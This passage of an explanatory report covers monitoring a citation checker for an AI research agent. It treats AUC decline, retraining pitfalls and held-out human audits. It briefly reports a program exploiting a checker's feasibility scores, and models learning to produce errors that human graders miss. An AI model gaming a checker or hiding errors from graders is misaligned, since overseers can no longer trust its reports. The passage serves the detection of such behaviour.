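*A*own is the probability that the checker scores a successful report above one with bad citations. *A*cross is the probability that it scores a successful report above one that is only incomplete. A perfect citation checker has an *A*own of 1 and an *A*cross of ½, because it doesn't measure completeness. Its AUC is therefore 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is the share of failed reports that are only incomplete. If *q* is 20% early in training, the AUC is 0.90. Once the agent has learned to cite well and *q* reaches 96%, the AUC is 0.52, barely better than chance, even though the checker still judges citations perfectly.

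Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with a model that solved maths problems. As its success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the AUC of a checker for answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though the checker could still detect badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

An overseer who sees such a fall might retrain the checker on the agent's latest output and make it worse. The researchers tried this with four checkers for programs that process heart signals within limits on speed and memory. Before retraining, the checkers separated programs that met the limits from those that didn't with an AUC of 1.00. After retraining on recent programs labelled by overall success, their AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.91. Labelling the programs by whether they met the limits helped, but one checker's AUC still fell to 0.77 because recent programs rarely broke the limits. Mixing in an equal number of older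 programs kept all four at 1.00.

The study didn't test citations, and it is mainly about how good checkers get misjudged. But in one of its controls, a program exploited a checker by producing engine designs that the checker rated 0.9999 for feasibility, when only 1.8% were feasible. A low AUC on fresh output could mean either that this is happening or that the checker is perfect and few errors are left to find.

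The overseer needs two tests of the citation checker. The first runs the checker on a permanent collection of known bad citations, including kinds the agent no longer produces, to see whether it still catches them. In the second, people grade random citations from new reports to see whether the agent now makes errors the checker wasn't trained to catch. The overseer can add those errors to the collection and retrain the checker on old and new failures together.

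A model's internal activations might help people choose what to grade. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of one small model. On new questions, the classifier ranked a fabricated citation above a real one 89% of the time, while a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Using such a classifier as a reward would be risky, because the model might learn to fabricate in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

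Human graders also miss some kinds of errors, and an agent trained on their verdicts could learn which ones, as Wen and colleagues' models did. The overseer should therefore keep some human audits out of the reward, preferably using different graders and giving them more time for each citation. If the failure rate in those audits rises along with the agent's reward, the agent is probably learning to produce errors that the training checks miss.
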